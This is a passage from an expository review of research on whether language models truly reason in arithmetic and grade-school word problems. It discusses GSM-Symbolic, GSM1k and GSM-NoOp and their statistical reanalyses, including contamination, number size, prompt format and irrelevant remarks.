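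Whether the long-range dependency is a mirage depends partly on how the term is defined. The leading digits of a product depend on digits at the far end of both factors in any layout. On the grid, that information travels one cell at a time, and the largest problems took 4,106 steps. The two-layer transformer connects those distant digits directly. The grid uses many local steps instead of long-range connections, which suits a network that can run for as many steps as it needs.

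### Which methods models favor

Those experiments used small networks built for one task. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, tried to find out which multiplication method large general models tend to use. They compared the column method that schools teach, *decomposition* (47 × 36 = 40 × 36 + 7 × 36), and rounding followed by a correction (49 × 51 = 50² − 1).

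The researchers put a short description of one method after each problem and measured how low the model's probability for that description was compared with neutral text, rather than letting the model solve the problem freely. A lower score means the method is more natural for the model. They tested two models from the Qwen3-VL family, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, and presented the problems both as text and as images.

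Decomposition had the best (lowest) score of the three methods in all four cases. In the larger model, however, all three methods scored worse than the neutral text, so decomposition was only the least disfavored. In the smaller model with text, decomposition scored 0.51 below neutral and the other two methods scored 0.44 below. That lead of 0.07 is small compared with the variation between different wordings of the same method, which was typically about 0.39.

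Each test problem was chosen so that one of three methods was clearly the most efficient. The method with the best score was the most efficient one in only 29 to 34 percent of cases. Each method was the most efficient for about a third of the problems, so a model that favored the same method every time would do about as well. The results therefore provide no evidence that these models choose a method to suit the problem.

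Balter and colleagues also trained small add-ons to the models' weights, each on about 1,000 worked examples of a single method. Across 432 comparisons for each model, the add-ons corrected 1 wrong answer in the smaller model and made 113 right answers wrong. In the larger model, they corrected 4 and made 117 wrong. The researchers infer that the original models have a well-tuned way of choosing between methods. However, an add-on that taught only the style of worked solutions, and no particular method, also lowered accuracy, so the harm may come from disturbing the model in general. The researchers caution that their test doesn't directly reveal a model's internal algorithm.

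Their accuracy results are easier to interpret. They measured difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits in both factors by the number of nonzero digits, which gives 64 for two four-digit factors without zeros. GPT-5.4's predicted accuracy fell to 50 percent at about 69. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote at least ten times as much as the other models, made no mistakes up to 100 and began to slip only at around 360, or factors of about ten digits each.

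### Rules of thumb, algorithms and architecture

Rules of thumb can together amount to an algorithm. If a network adding two-digit numbers always gets the last digit right and always estimates the sum with an error of less than 5, it will never make a mistake. A program that followed those two rules would be an algorithm for two-digit addition. Llama 3 70B's near-perfect subtraction could likewise come from rules that together leave only one possible answer.

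Such a method does not extend as far as long addition. An estimate to within 5 is fairly rough for a sum around 95 but almost exact for one around 10 million, where the network would need another way to find the middle digits. It could apply the same method to short pieces of the numbers, but then it would also need to align the pieces and pass carries between them. GPT-3.5 and Codex often made mistakes in steps like these, even though they handled the small sums well.

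The two-layer multiplication network is the opposite case. Internally, it seems to follow an orderly algorithm that stores, retrieves and adds partial products. But its heads attend to digits at particular positions, and the researchers tested it only on four-digit factors. It may well fail at five digits, as GPT-3 failed just beyond its training sizes. An experimenter who saw only that failure might conclude that the network matched patterns, and wrongly infer that it had no algorithm.

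These findings count against the simplest version of the pattern-matching hypothesis, which is that models copy solutions they have seen. Neither the rule neurons nor Haiku's two paths store answers to particular problems, and both work on combinations that the models are unlikely to have seen. The findings fit much better with the idea that models use many rules, each of which works for a limited range of inputs. But they come from short problems that models answered at once, so they don't show what a reasoning model does when it works through a long problem in writing.

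The training results, like GPT-2 Small's success, weaken the claim that the transformer architecture causes failures at multiplication. The same two-layer design got 1, 99 or 100 percent of four-digit products right, depending only on how the researchers trained it.

The architecture may still be partly responsible. A different kind of network might find the right connections from questions and answers alone, in which case the failure would come from combining a transformer with this training method. Success at four digits also doesn't show that a transformer can be trained to multiply numbers of every length. The grid network did extend its procedure that way, but its layout, local connections and training examples already contained most of the algorithm.

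## GSM-Symbolic: grade-school problems with new names, numbers and clauses

Unlike a multiplication problem, a word problem requires the solver to work out what to calculate. Word problems can also use small numbers, so a model is less likely to fail just because it can't multiply long ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names, numbers and clauses in grade-school word problems and found that models usually became less accurate. They took this as evidence that the models were matching patterns from their training data. Two later analyses found this evidence weaker than it looked, partly because some of the drop in accuracy could be due to chance and partly because the new problems had larger numbers.

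### The original problems and the templates

The problems come from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 from OpenAI. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced it to help diagnose why language models did badly at multi-step math problems. The problems need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, but even the largest models of the time did not score well. By 2024, GPT-4o was solving 95 percent of the 1,319 test questions. The questions had been public for three years, so contamination of the training data could explain part of the improvement.

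Mirzadeh and colleagues chose 100 of the test questions at random and turned each into a template. One question lists the toys a woman gets out for her nephew and asks how many bouncy balls came in a tube she has just bought. The solver has to add up the other toys and subtract the sum from the total. The template replaces the numbers with variables, gives each variable a range, and requires the parts to add up to the total:

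| Quantity | Original question | Range in the template | One variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 | 71 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 | 47 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 | 30 |
| All toys | 62 | 100 to 500 | 238 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 | 90 |

The researchers generated 50 variants of each template and reviewed ten of them by hand. They arranged the 5,000 variants in 50 sets of 100, each with one variant of every template. Each model therefore got 50 scores on tests that differed only in names and numbers. The researchers tested 25 models, of which 21 were open models with up to 27 billion parameters and four were from OpenAI. Every prompt included eight examples with written solution steps before the question.

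GSM-Symbolic also varied the difficulty of problems by removing a clause or adding one or two. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs 10 × 0.60 + 50 × 0.50 = $31. Removing the price drop raises the cost to $36. Adding a clause that lowers the price again, to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, brings the cost to $24. A second extra clause gives a 25 percent discount on bills over $10, reducing the cost to $18.

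The table gives results for two small open models from Microsoft (Phi-2 and Phi-3.5-mini) and the four OpenAI models. Every column after the first uses new names and numbers.

| Model | Original questions | One clause fewer | Same clauses | One clause more | Two clauses more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 53.0% | 41.4% | 23.3% | 8.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 87.6% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% |
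| GPT-4o mini | 95.0% | 92.5% | 91.7% | 81.1% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.4% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.9% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 93.6% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% |

New names and numbers lowered Phi-2's accuracy by 11.6 percentage points and Phi-3.5-mini's by 5.9, but made almost no difference to GPT-4o. The GSM-Symbolic paper says that all models did worse on these variants, but its results show that only 22 of the 25 did, and o1-mini was one of the exceptions. Extra clauses lowered the small models' accuracy much more than new numbers did, but o1-preview was slightly more accurate with one or two extra clauses than with none.

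The researchers also changed names and numbers separately. When they changed only the names, the average score stayed much closer to the score on the original questions, and scores varied less from set to set. Changing the numbers lowered the average and increased the variation for almost all models, and changing both usually had the largest effect.

### From lower scores to pattern matching

Mirzadeh and colleagues base their case for pattern matching on both the average scores and their variation. They argue that changing a name or number should not affect a pupil who understands the problem, but might affect a model that compares each question with similar ones from its training, because some variants would resemble familiar problems more than others. They expect good matches to become harder to find as a problem gets more clauses, which would explain why accuracy fell and variation grew.

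GSM-Symbolic also argues that the number of steps grows linearly with the number of clauses, while accuracy falls faster and faster. But it acknowledges that adding a clause doesn't always add exactly one step. The phone problem takes one operation in its easiest version, four in its original version, seven with one extra clause and eight with two, not counting the check that the bill is over $10. A faster drop in accuracy could therefore reflect uneven growth in the number of steps.

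Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, made from 50 separate templates. The model improved slightly on problems with one extra clause but got worse on problems with two. Putting solved examples with one extra clause in the prompt didn't help with two extra clauses either. GPT-3 similarly failed on multiplication problems just larger than those it was trained on. Mirzadeh and colleagues infer that more training data will not improve reasoning, but one small model and one training recipe are too little evidence for such a general conclusion.

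### How much scores vary by chance

In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) replied that the variation was unsurprising. Suppose a model answers each of *N* questions correctly with probability *p*, and its result on one question does not affect the others. The number of correct answers then follows a binomial distribution, whose variance is

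*Np*(1 − *p*) = *N*[1/4 − (*p* − 1/2)²].

The variance is largest when *p* is one half and shrinks as *p* moves toward 0 or 1. For a set of 100 questions, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 2.2 points at 95 percent accuracy, 4 points at 80 percent and 5 points at 50 percent. A model's scores must therefore vary more as its accuracy falls from 95 percent toward 50 percent, whatever causes its mistakes.

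Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores on the 50 sets differed by about 15 points. At 82.1 percent accuracy, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 17 points.

The formula also makes a prediction that the pattern-matching explanation does not. If a model's accuracy is already below 50 percent, its scores should vary *less* as the problems get harder. This table compares the standard deviations that the formula gives with those that Mirzadeh and colleagues measured:

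| Version | Phi-3.5-mini: accuracy | Formula / measured | Phi-2: accuracy | Formula / measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clause fewer | 87.6% | 3.3 / 2.0 | 53.0% | 5.0 / 3.1 |
| Same clauses | 82.1% | 3.8 / 3.4 | 41.4% | 4.9 / 3.6 |
| One clause more | 64.8% | 4.8 / 5.4 | 23.3% | 4.2 / 4.1 |
| Two clauses more | 44.8% | 5.0 / 6.3 | 8.9% | 2.8 / 3.3 |

Phi-2's scores varied less with two extra clauses than with one, as the formula predicts. This contradicts the GSM-Symbolic paper's claim that variation grows with difficulty in every model.

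The measured variation on the easier versions is smaller than the formula predicts, probably because some questions are easy for a model and others are hard. For example, a model that always solves the same 50 questions and always fails the other 50 scores exactly 50 percent every time. Phi-3.5-mini's variation with two extra clauses is larger than the formula predicts, and differences between questions can't explain that. Mistakes on different questions in a set may have tended to occur together, or the sets may have had fewer than 100 questions. The larger variation isn't evidence of pattern matching in particular.

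Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that the binomial model misses their point. They say that someone who truly understood a problem would solve it every time, so language models should be compared with a solver whose results never vary. They took the questions that a model had answered correctly in their original form and measured how often it still answered them correctly when only the names were changed. Gemma2-9B, a model from Google, got some of these wrong.

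This shows that an irrelevant detail can affect whether a model gets a problem right. But the test compares the model with a solver that never makes a mistake, so a model that uses a general procedure and sometimes slips would also fail. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that people also make mistakes on such problems, though they think people make very few when they can write down their work.

### Testing the fall in accuracy

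The claim that accuracy falls does not depend on the argument about variation. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested for a drop by comparing each model's 50 scores on the variants with its single score on the originals. Nearly all the differences they tested were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences that large.

Mirzadeh and colleagues' test assumes that a model's score on the original questions is exact, but that score comes from only 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini got 88 of them right, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 80 to 93 percent for its underlying accuracy. Its average on the variants, 82.1 percent, lies inside that interval. Ivanova and colleagues therefore used a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores. By that test, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1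 and Phi-2) and one did significantly better (Llama3-8b). Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that most of their results are not significant under the assumptions of this second test, but they reject those assumptions.

Two of those four differences probably come from errors in the published table. It gives Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version the same average and standard deviation on the variants, although they scored 61 and 74 percent on the originals. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version also share one result on the variants, although they scored 50 and 33 percent on the originals. Most likely, someone entered one model's results for both models in each pair. When another group reran the test, Gemma-7b's accuracy hardly changed and Llama3-8b's fell.

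With only 100 original questions, this test will usually miss a drop of 5 or 6 points, so a difference that isn't significant may still be real. The test also doesn't account for the templates that the originals and variants share, because Ivanova and colleagues didn't have the results for individual questions.

The original questions share templates with the variants, so they can be treated as a 51st set. Phi-2's score on the originals is 3.3 standard deviations above its average on the variants, which is very unlikely to be chance. Phi-3.5-mini's score is 1.7 standard deviations above its average, which is borderline, and GPT-4o's is almost exactly at its average.

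Ivanova and colleagues also tested the models as a group. Because related models tend to succeed and fail together, they picked one model from each of seven families or types. Their test ranks the changes in accuracy by size and compares the ranks of the rises and falls. If accuracy were unchanged, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur 4.7 percent of the time with the largest model from each family or type and 7.8 percent with the smallest. They call this weak evidence of a decline.

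### The new numbers were larger

Harder arithmetic could help explain a real decline. In the problem about toys, the original total is 62 and the answer is 14, but the template only produces totals above 100 and answers of about 85 or more, so the additions are harder than in the original.

Ivanova and colleagues estimated how much this matters by giving two small models plain additions of different lengths and using the results to calculate each model's chance of getting all three calculations in the toy problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance was 86.6 percent with numbers close to the original ones and 82.1 percent with the template's numbers. This difference of 4.5 points is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on GSM-Symbolic as a whole. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points.

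The estimate for Phi-3.5-mini comes from a single template, and Ivanova and colleagues present it as a reason to check the others. Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered the size of the numbers, and found that the variants had more three-digit answers than the originals and fewer short ones. They judged that numbers of this size gave modern models little trouble. They also checked whether the two sides were equal in the equations that the instruction-tuned Gemma2-9b wrote in its solutions. The equations were correct 98.9 percent of the time on the originals and 98.3 percent on the variants.

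Small differences in accuracy per calculation add up over a whole solution. If a problem takes four calculations, those rates imply a 95.7 percent chance of making no errors on the originals and 93.4 percent on the variants. That difference would account for about 2 of the 8 points Gemma2-9b lost. Larger numbers may therefore explain most of the decline in one small model but only a minor part in another.

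Arithmetic slips explain much less of the drop in accuracy from extra clauses, and they are not its main cause. With two extra clauses, 97.1 percent of Gemma2-9b's equations were correct. At that rate, even if every solution needed eight calculations, the model would have avoided slips in about 79 percent of the problems, but it solved only 42 percent. In the rest of its failures, it must usually have chosen the wrong calculations, left some out or misread the question. A longer problem gives any solver more opportunities for such mistakes, so this result doesn't show that the model was matching patterns.

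### A reanalysis question by question

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the main comparison on 20 of the open models, which gave them results for each question. They did not test the versions with more or fewer clauses.

Their analysis allows for the fact that some questions are harder than others for a given model, whatever the numbers. An original question and its 50 variants share much of this difficulty, so 5,000 variants of 100 questions provide less information than 5,000 unrelated questions would. For each model, Długosz and colleagues assume that the probability *p* of a correct answer follows

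log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bV* + *u*ᵢ.

Here, *a* is the model's general level on the original questions, and *V* is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. *u*ᵢ is how much easier or harder question *i* is than average. It is called a *random effect* because the analysis treats the 100 questions as a random sample from a larger population of them. The main quantity of interest is *b*, the effect of replacing an original with a variant. To measure how much the estimate of *b* depends on which questions were sampled, the researchers drew 100 questions from the 100 with replacement, so that some appeared several times and others not at all. They repeated this 2,000 times, estimating *b* each time.

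The change was significant for eight of the 20 models, all of which did worse on the variants. An earlier calculation using a quicker approximation had counted ten significant changes. In 20 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, about one will be significant by chance even if nothing has changed. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's result remained significant. Its accuracy fell from 60 percent on the originals to 40 percent on the variants.

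The decline is probably more common than these counts suggest. In the rerun, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Many of the models are related and all answered the same questions, so their results aren't independent, but such a consistent decline still suggests that the variants were harder for this group of models. We can't tell from these scores whether the originals were easier because of their numbers or because the models had seen them before.

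### Does number size explain the decline?

Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the variants have larger numbers across the whole test. To measure the effect of larger numbers, they added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in a question, which roughly counts their digits. The total is 5.1 for the original toy problem, which contains 31, 8, 9 and 62, and 7.4 for the variant with 71, 47, 30 and 238. They added this total to the formula so that *b* would measure the effect of the variants at a given number size.

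The effect of the variants was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Długosz and colleagues say that number size accounts for the significance in these cases, but that doesn't mean it accounts for the decline. They express the effect as an *odds ratio*, the factor by which the odds of a correct answer change. An odds ratio of 0.5 would turn odds of 4 to 1 (80 percent accuracy) into 2 to 1 (67 percent).

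| Model | Odds ratio, all variants | Odds ratio at a given number size |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| gemma-7b-it | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| gemma-2b | 0.42 | 0.49 |

Number size explains about half of Phi-3.5-mini's decline in log-odds, which is consistent with Ivanova and colleagues' suspicion. But the two Gemma models' odds ratios hardly changed. Their results had been barely significant, so a small change was enough to make them non-significant. The effect of the variants remained significant in the other four models, including Phi-2.

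### Different prompts, different causes

Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight models four other prompts, which changed the solutions in the eight examples but not the test questions. One prompt reworded the solutions, and another divided them into the given quantities, the quantity to find and the calculation. With the other two, the model wrote a short Python program, which a computer ran. The model therefore didn't have to do the arithmetic, but it still had to choose the right calculation.

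Phi-2 still did significantly worse on the variants than on the originals with both ordinary-language prompts, but not with either code prompt. When it wrote simple programs, it solved 67 percent of the variants and 63 percent of the originals. Długosz and colleagues conclude that Phi-2 mainly had trouble with the arithmetic. Phi-2 had the largest and most reliable decline of all the models, so it might otherwise have seemed the strongest evidence for pattern matching.

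The researchers suggest other causes for other models. Gemma-2b no longer did worse on the variants than on the originals when the prompt told it to list the quantities first, so it may have had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to which object. But it solved at most 21 percent of the questions with any prompt, so this is weak evidence. Llama-3-8B did much worse on both originals and variants when the researchers changed the ordinary-language prompt, and it often gave no answer. They think following an unfamiliar format interfered with solving the problem.

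For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, a model trained for math, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for the decline except patterns learned in training. In both models, the decline was significant only with the original prompt, and it remained significant after controlling for number size. They reached this explanation by elimination, and the gemma-2-9b results also fit a simpler one based on the prompt's format. With the original prompt, the model solved 61 percent of the variants and 69 percent of the original problems. With the prompt that listed the quantities first, it solved 71 and 72 percent. It therefore solved the variants about as well as the original problems when the examples had a clearer layout. Długosz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out extreme sensitivity to the prompt's format.

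Some wrong answers don't fit neatly into any of these categories. In one variant, the first paid hour of a car rental costs $13 and "each hour after that is twice the cost." This could mean that every later hour costs $26 or that the price doubles each hour. Phi-2's answer used the second reading but continued doubling the price past the fortieth hour, although the rental lasted only six hours.

### Larger numbers also cause errors of logic

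Both reanalyses treat arithmetic errors as separate from failures of reasoning. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that larger numbers cause arithmetic errors and also make some models choose the wrong calculation. If larger numbers caused only arithmetic errors, a drop in accuracy due to number size would not show whether a model understood the problem.

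Researchers took 100 GSM8K questions with one- and two-digit numbers and made new versions at six levels. At the first level, the new numbers had as many digits as the originals. At the sixth, they ranged from 1 million to 10 million. For example, a teacher's 5 dance classes a day became 3,124,213. In problems with multiplication, the researchers enlarged only one of the numbers being multiplied, to keep the answers manageable. Each of nine models answered 5,000 questions at every level.

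To separate errors of logic from slips in calculating or copying a number, the researchers had GPT-4o translate each wrong solution into a program that followed the same reasoning. If the program gave the right answer, they counted the error as a slip. Otherwise, they counted it as an error of logic. In a manual check of 200 classifications, 197 were correct.

An answer that Długosz and colleagues quote shows why arithmetic errors and errors of logic need separating. Given the variant of the toy problem, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 added 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted the total of 238 from that sum, got −80, and wrote that the problem contained an error. Correcting the addition would give −90 instead of the correct answer, 90, so Shrestha and colleagues would count this as an error of logic.

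From the first level to the sixth, the share of answers with logical errors rose by 14 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B, by 10 in WizardMath 7B, and by about 4 in Phi-3 Mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but hardly changed in GPT-4o. The correct reasoning was the same at every level, so a model that reasoned independently of the numbers should not have been affected. Shrestha and colleagues conjecture that large numbers were rare in the math problems the models had trained on. Most of the increase came by the third level, where numbers run from 1,000 to 10,000, and the researchers suggest this is because all numbers beyond some size may be about equally unfamiliar.

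This weakens the argument that a decline due to number size is unrelated to reasoning. In most of the models, the choice of calculation depended partly on the numbers, as would be expected if their skill were tied to familiar problems. However, the numbers in GSM-Symbolic grew much less, mostly to two or three digits, so the effect there should be smaller. Some of the problems with enlarged numbers are also absurd, and a model might misread a question about millions of dance classes a day because it looks like a mistake.

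The first level is a better test of contamination than GSM-Symbolic, because the new numbers have as many digits as the old ones and the analysis excludes slips. Gemma 2 2B made logical errors 6 points more often on the new versions than on the original questions, and Mistral 7B made them 4 points more often. The difference was about 1 point for GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B, and two other models made slightly fewer logical errors on the new versions. Each model answered the original 100 questions only once, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

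### Entirely new problems

A template variant keeps the structure of a published question. If a model has learned that the toy problem calls for three additions or subtractions in a certain order, that knowledge still helps when the numbers change. Unpublished problems remove this advantage as well.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) made such a test, GSM1k, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K without help from language models. In one problem, Lee bought 6 shares at $40 each, and the task is to find the price per share that would give him a profit of $24 (the answer is $44). The researchers matched GSM1k to GSM8K on the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers, so larger answers are unlikely to explain any drop in accuracy on GSM1k.

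They also used human annotators to check whether the new problems matched the old ones. Annotators asked to pick out the one new problem in a group of five were right 22 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Other annotators solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones in 15 minutes. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two older models whose training data predates GSM8K, did about equally well on both collections.

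Some newer models did up to 8 percent worse on the new problems. The decline was systematic in the Phi and Mistral families, whose models also did worse on GSM-Symbolic. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to decline more, as would be expected if their training data contained GSM8K problems, though the correlation was moderate. The leading models of early 2024, including GPT, Claude and Gemini models, showed little or no decline.

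Zhang and colleagues doubt that the strongest models did well because their developers kept the test questions out of the training data more carefully. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a decline, and they think it unlikely that the company took this care with only its largest model. They infer that a strong enough model learns to solve problems of this kind even if it has seen the test questions.

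The weaker models could not have relied on stored answers alone either. Phi-2 still solved more than half of the new problems in GSM1k, although its accuracy was 6 percent lower on them. But a system that combines pieces of remembered solutions could also solve new problems, so success on GSM1k doesn't show whether a model has a general procedure.

### Which models the findings apply to

There is good evidence that small open models from 2023 and 2024, as a group, tended to do worse on new versions of familiar problems. The typical loss was about 5 points. Contamination, larger numbers and the wording of the prompt probably all contributed, in proportions that differ between models. GPT-4o showed no measurable decline on GSM-Symbolic, and Shrestha and colleagues found almost none. Długosz and colleagues tested only open models with up to 27 billion parameters, and they warn that their results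 may not apply to the most capable systems.

The effect of extra clauses has held up better, since it is much larger and arithmetic slips do not explain most of it. GPT-4o mini matched GPT-4o on the original 100 GSM8K questions, but when two clauses were added, it solved 72 percent and GPT-4o solved 88 percent. Hosseini and colleagues found a similar difference between these two models when they chained problems in pairs. Both results suggest that models, especially cheaper ones, can score well on short, familiar problems and still be weak at combining more steps.

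O1-preview, an early reasoning model and the best in the study, solved between 92 and 96 percent of the problems with new names and numbers, however many clauses they had. This result does not support the GSM-Symbolic paper's broadest claim, that current language models are incapable of genuine logical reasoning. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that o1-preview did well at every level of difficulty, and base their case against it on problems with an added remark that is irrelevant to the answer.

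## GSM-NoOp: grade-school problems with an irrelevant remark

Mirzadeh and colleagues made GSM-NoOp by adding to each question a remark that seems to matter but doesn't affect the answer. (Programmers call an instruction that does nothing a "no-op.") In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." That makes 88 on Sunday and a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

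Such remarks lowered the accuracy of all 25 models. The table shows seven of them:

| Model | Without the remark | With the remark | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 41.4% | 11.2% | 27% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% | 22% |
| Gemma2-27B-it | 88.3% | 30.0% | 34% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.7% | 54.1% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% | 66% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% | 70% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% | 83% |

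The GSM-Symbolic paper reports drops of up to 65 percentage points, the largest being Phi-3-mini's, measured from its 83.7 percent score on the full GSM8K test. Mirzadeh and colleagues also write that newer models declined more than older ones, but this is partly because weak models had fewer points to lose. Phi-2 lost about half as many points as Phi-3-mini, yet both kept only about a quarter of their score.

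The GSM-NoOp result is the strongest in the paper. By the test that Ivanova and colleagues used in ICLR Blogposts, new names and numbers significantly changed the scores of only a few models, but every model did significantly worse on GSM-NoOp.

Several explanations for other failures don't apply here. The remark adds no step to the solution, so errors have no extra chance to build up. The questions come from the same templates as the variants without remarks, so larger numbers are an unlikely cause. Extra text doesn't explain the errors of the best model, o1-preview, because adding relevant clauses hadn't lowered its accuracy.

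Mirzadeh and colleagues think that models turn statements into operations without understanding them. For example, models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context. The researchers suggest that similar problems in the training data required subtraction and contained only the information needed to solve them. A model trained on such problems could learn to use every number in a question.

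Two more of their examples fit this account. In one, the solver has to work out what Liam should pay now for school supplies, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year." The supplies now cost $291, but o1-preview took off 10 percent and answered $261.90. In the other, someone buys 10 loaves at $9 each and 10 muffins at $3 each, and plans to donate 3 loaves and 2 muffins. The loaves cost $60 more than the muffins, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39.

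### Eight worked examples of the same question

Mirzadeh and colleagues also replaced the usual eight GSM8K examples with eight solved variants of the test question. For the kiwi problem, this would mean eight solutions that add up three days of picking, followed by the same question with new numbers and the remark about small kiwis. Accuracy stayed within its normal range of variation for the models they highlight. Some models that did much worse on ordinary questions improved considerably, which the researchers find notable but don't explain.

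They conclude that the problem is too deep for examples in the prompt to fix. Ivanova and colleagues point out that the result might instead suggest that the models are bad at matching patterns in the prompt. A model that copied the eight solutions and filled in the new numbers would have answered 190. To keep the pattern-matching hypothesis, one has to add that patterns from training override those in the prompt, which may be true but which this experiment doesn't show.

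The eight examples also give a solver some reason to use the remark. None of them contains such a remark, so it is the only new element in the final question and might seem to be the point of it. Another prompt in the study instead used eight other solved questions from GSM-NoOp, each with a remark that the solution ignores. Llama3-8B did no better with this prompt, and Phi-3 did slightly worse. These two models therefore probably did not fail only because the original prompt left unclear whether to use the remark. Both are small, however, and a more capable model might have learned from the new examples to ignore it.

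### Is the remark really irrelevant?

People seldom mention a detail that has no bearing on their question, so someone who says that five kiwis were small may mean that those five shouldn't count. If so, a model that subtracts them is making a reasonable guess about the speaker's meaning, and its answer is weak evidence about its ability to reason. This reply is more convincing for the kiwi question, since a fruit grower might well discard small kiwis, than for the question about Liam, where there is little apparent reason to use last year's prices.

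A replication in 2026 tested the reply on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so the replicators had Claude Opus 4.6 write an irrelevant remark for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, using the paper's three published examples as a guide. They discarded malformed results, which left 945 questions. Accuracy on these fell by almost exactly as much as in the original study.

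Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged whether each remark was irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. GPT-5.5 classed only 117 of the 945 as irrelevant. On those 117 questions, the three models scored 0 to 2 points lower with the remark than without it. Neither these differences nor those on the larger set that Claude Opus accepted were statistically distinguishable from zero. The replicators conclude that the models had sensibly judged that the other remarks might matter.

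Some of the remarks were rightly rejected. In one, officials review three of Qasim's baskets and confirm that they were worth two points instead of three. That is a good reason to lower his total, so the test would be wrong to count a lower total as an error. The scoring may also have counted some correct answers as errors. Following the original study, the replicators took the last number in a response as the answer, so a response that gave 190 and then mentioned that 185 of the kiwis were of normal size would have been marked wrong.

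But the replication doesn't show how many of the original questions were ambiguous, because outsiders still can't see them. The similar drop before filtering suggests that the new questions resembled the old ones but doesn't prove it, since two sets of questions can be equally hard for different reasons.

Models also wrote and judged the remarks, and the two judges often disagreed. Claude accepted 36 percent of the remarks and GPT-5.5 accepted 12 percent. Their *kappa*, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect, was 0.32.

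More seriously, the filter may have removed the remarks that mislead models. GPT-5.5 will probably call a remark ambiguous if it would use the remark itself, leaving only remarks that mislead no model. Its decisions don't clearly separate ambiguous remarks from clear ones. It rejected a remark that some goods had cost €12 each in a sale last month, but accepted one that a worker had taken three unpaid days off in an earlier month. Both describe an earlier time that the question isn't about. The rejected remark is also much like the one about inflation that misled o1-preview.

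The filtered test is also small, at 117 questions. For a model that is about 95 percent accurate, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, or somewhat more because many questions share a template. The result rules out a 30-point drop on the accepted remarks, but not a drop of 3 or 4 points.

People would make a better filter than models. If nearly everyone who reads the kiwi problem answers 190, then 185 is a mistake, even if the reasoning behind it is natural. Neither the original study nor the replication tested the questions on people.

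### Neighbors and shoe sizes

Ambiguity is a poor explanation for some earlier failures. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added a sentence to each of 100 fairly easy GSM8K problems. In one problem, Jeanne has 5 tickets and wants to go on three fairground rides that cost 13 tickets in total, so she needs 8 more. The added sentence might give someone's shoe size, or mention that Jeanne's neighbor rides 8 kilometers to the bus station every day. A reader would have no reason to think either number affects how many tickets she should buy.

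Codex, the OpenAI model that Zhou and colleagues had taught to add long numbers, solved 95.0 percent of the original problems but only 72.4 percent of a sample of 4,000 with an added irrelevant sentence. Part of the drop may reflect luck, because Shi and colleagues had chosen problems solvable with at least one of their prompts, and some of those original successes may have been lucky. Luck does not explain well why Codex solved 80.7 percent of the problems when the added sentence was off topic but 63.1 percent when it was on topic.

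Irrelevant sentences on the problem's topic did more harm than off-topic ones, such as a remark about a brother's shoe size, even though the on-topic sentences should read more naturally. *DIMSUM* (2025), a paper on the structure of math problems, points out that the shoe-size remark is so unrelated to the story that it makes the text awkward or even incoherent, which might itself cause errors.

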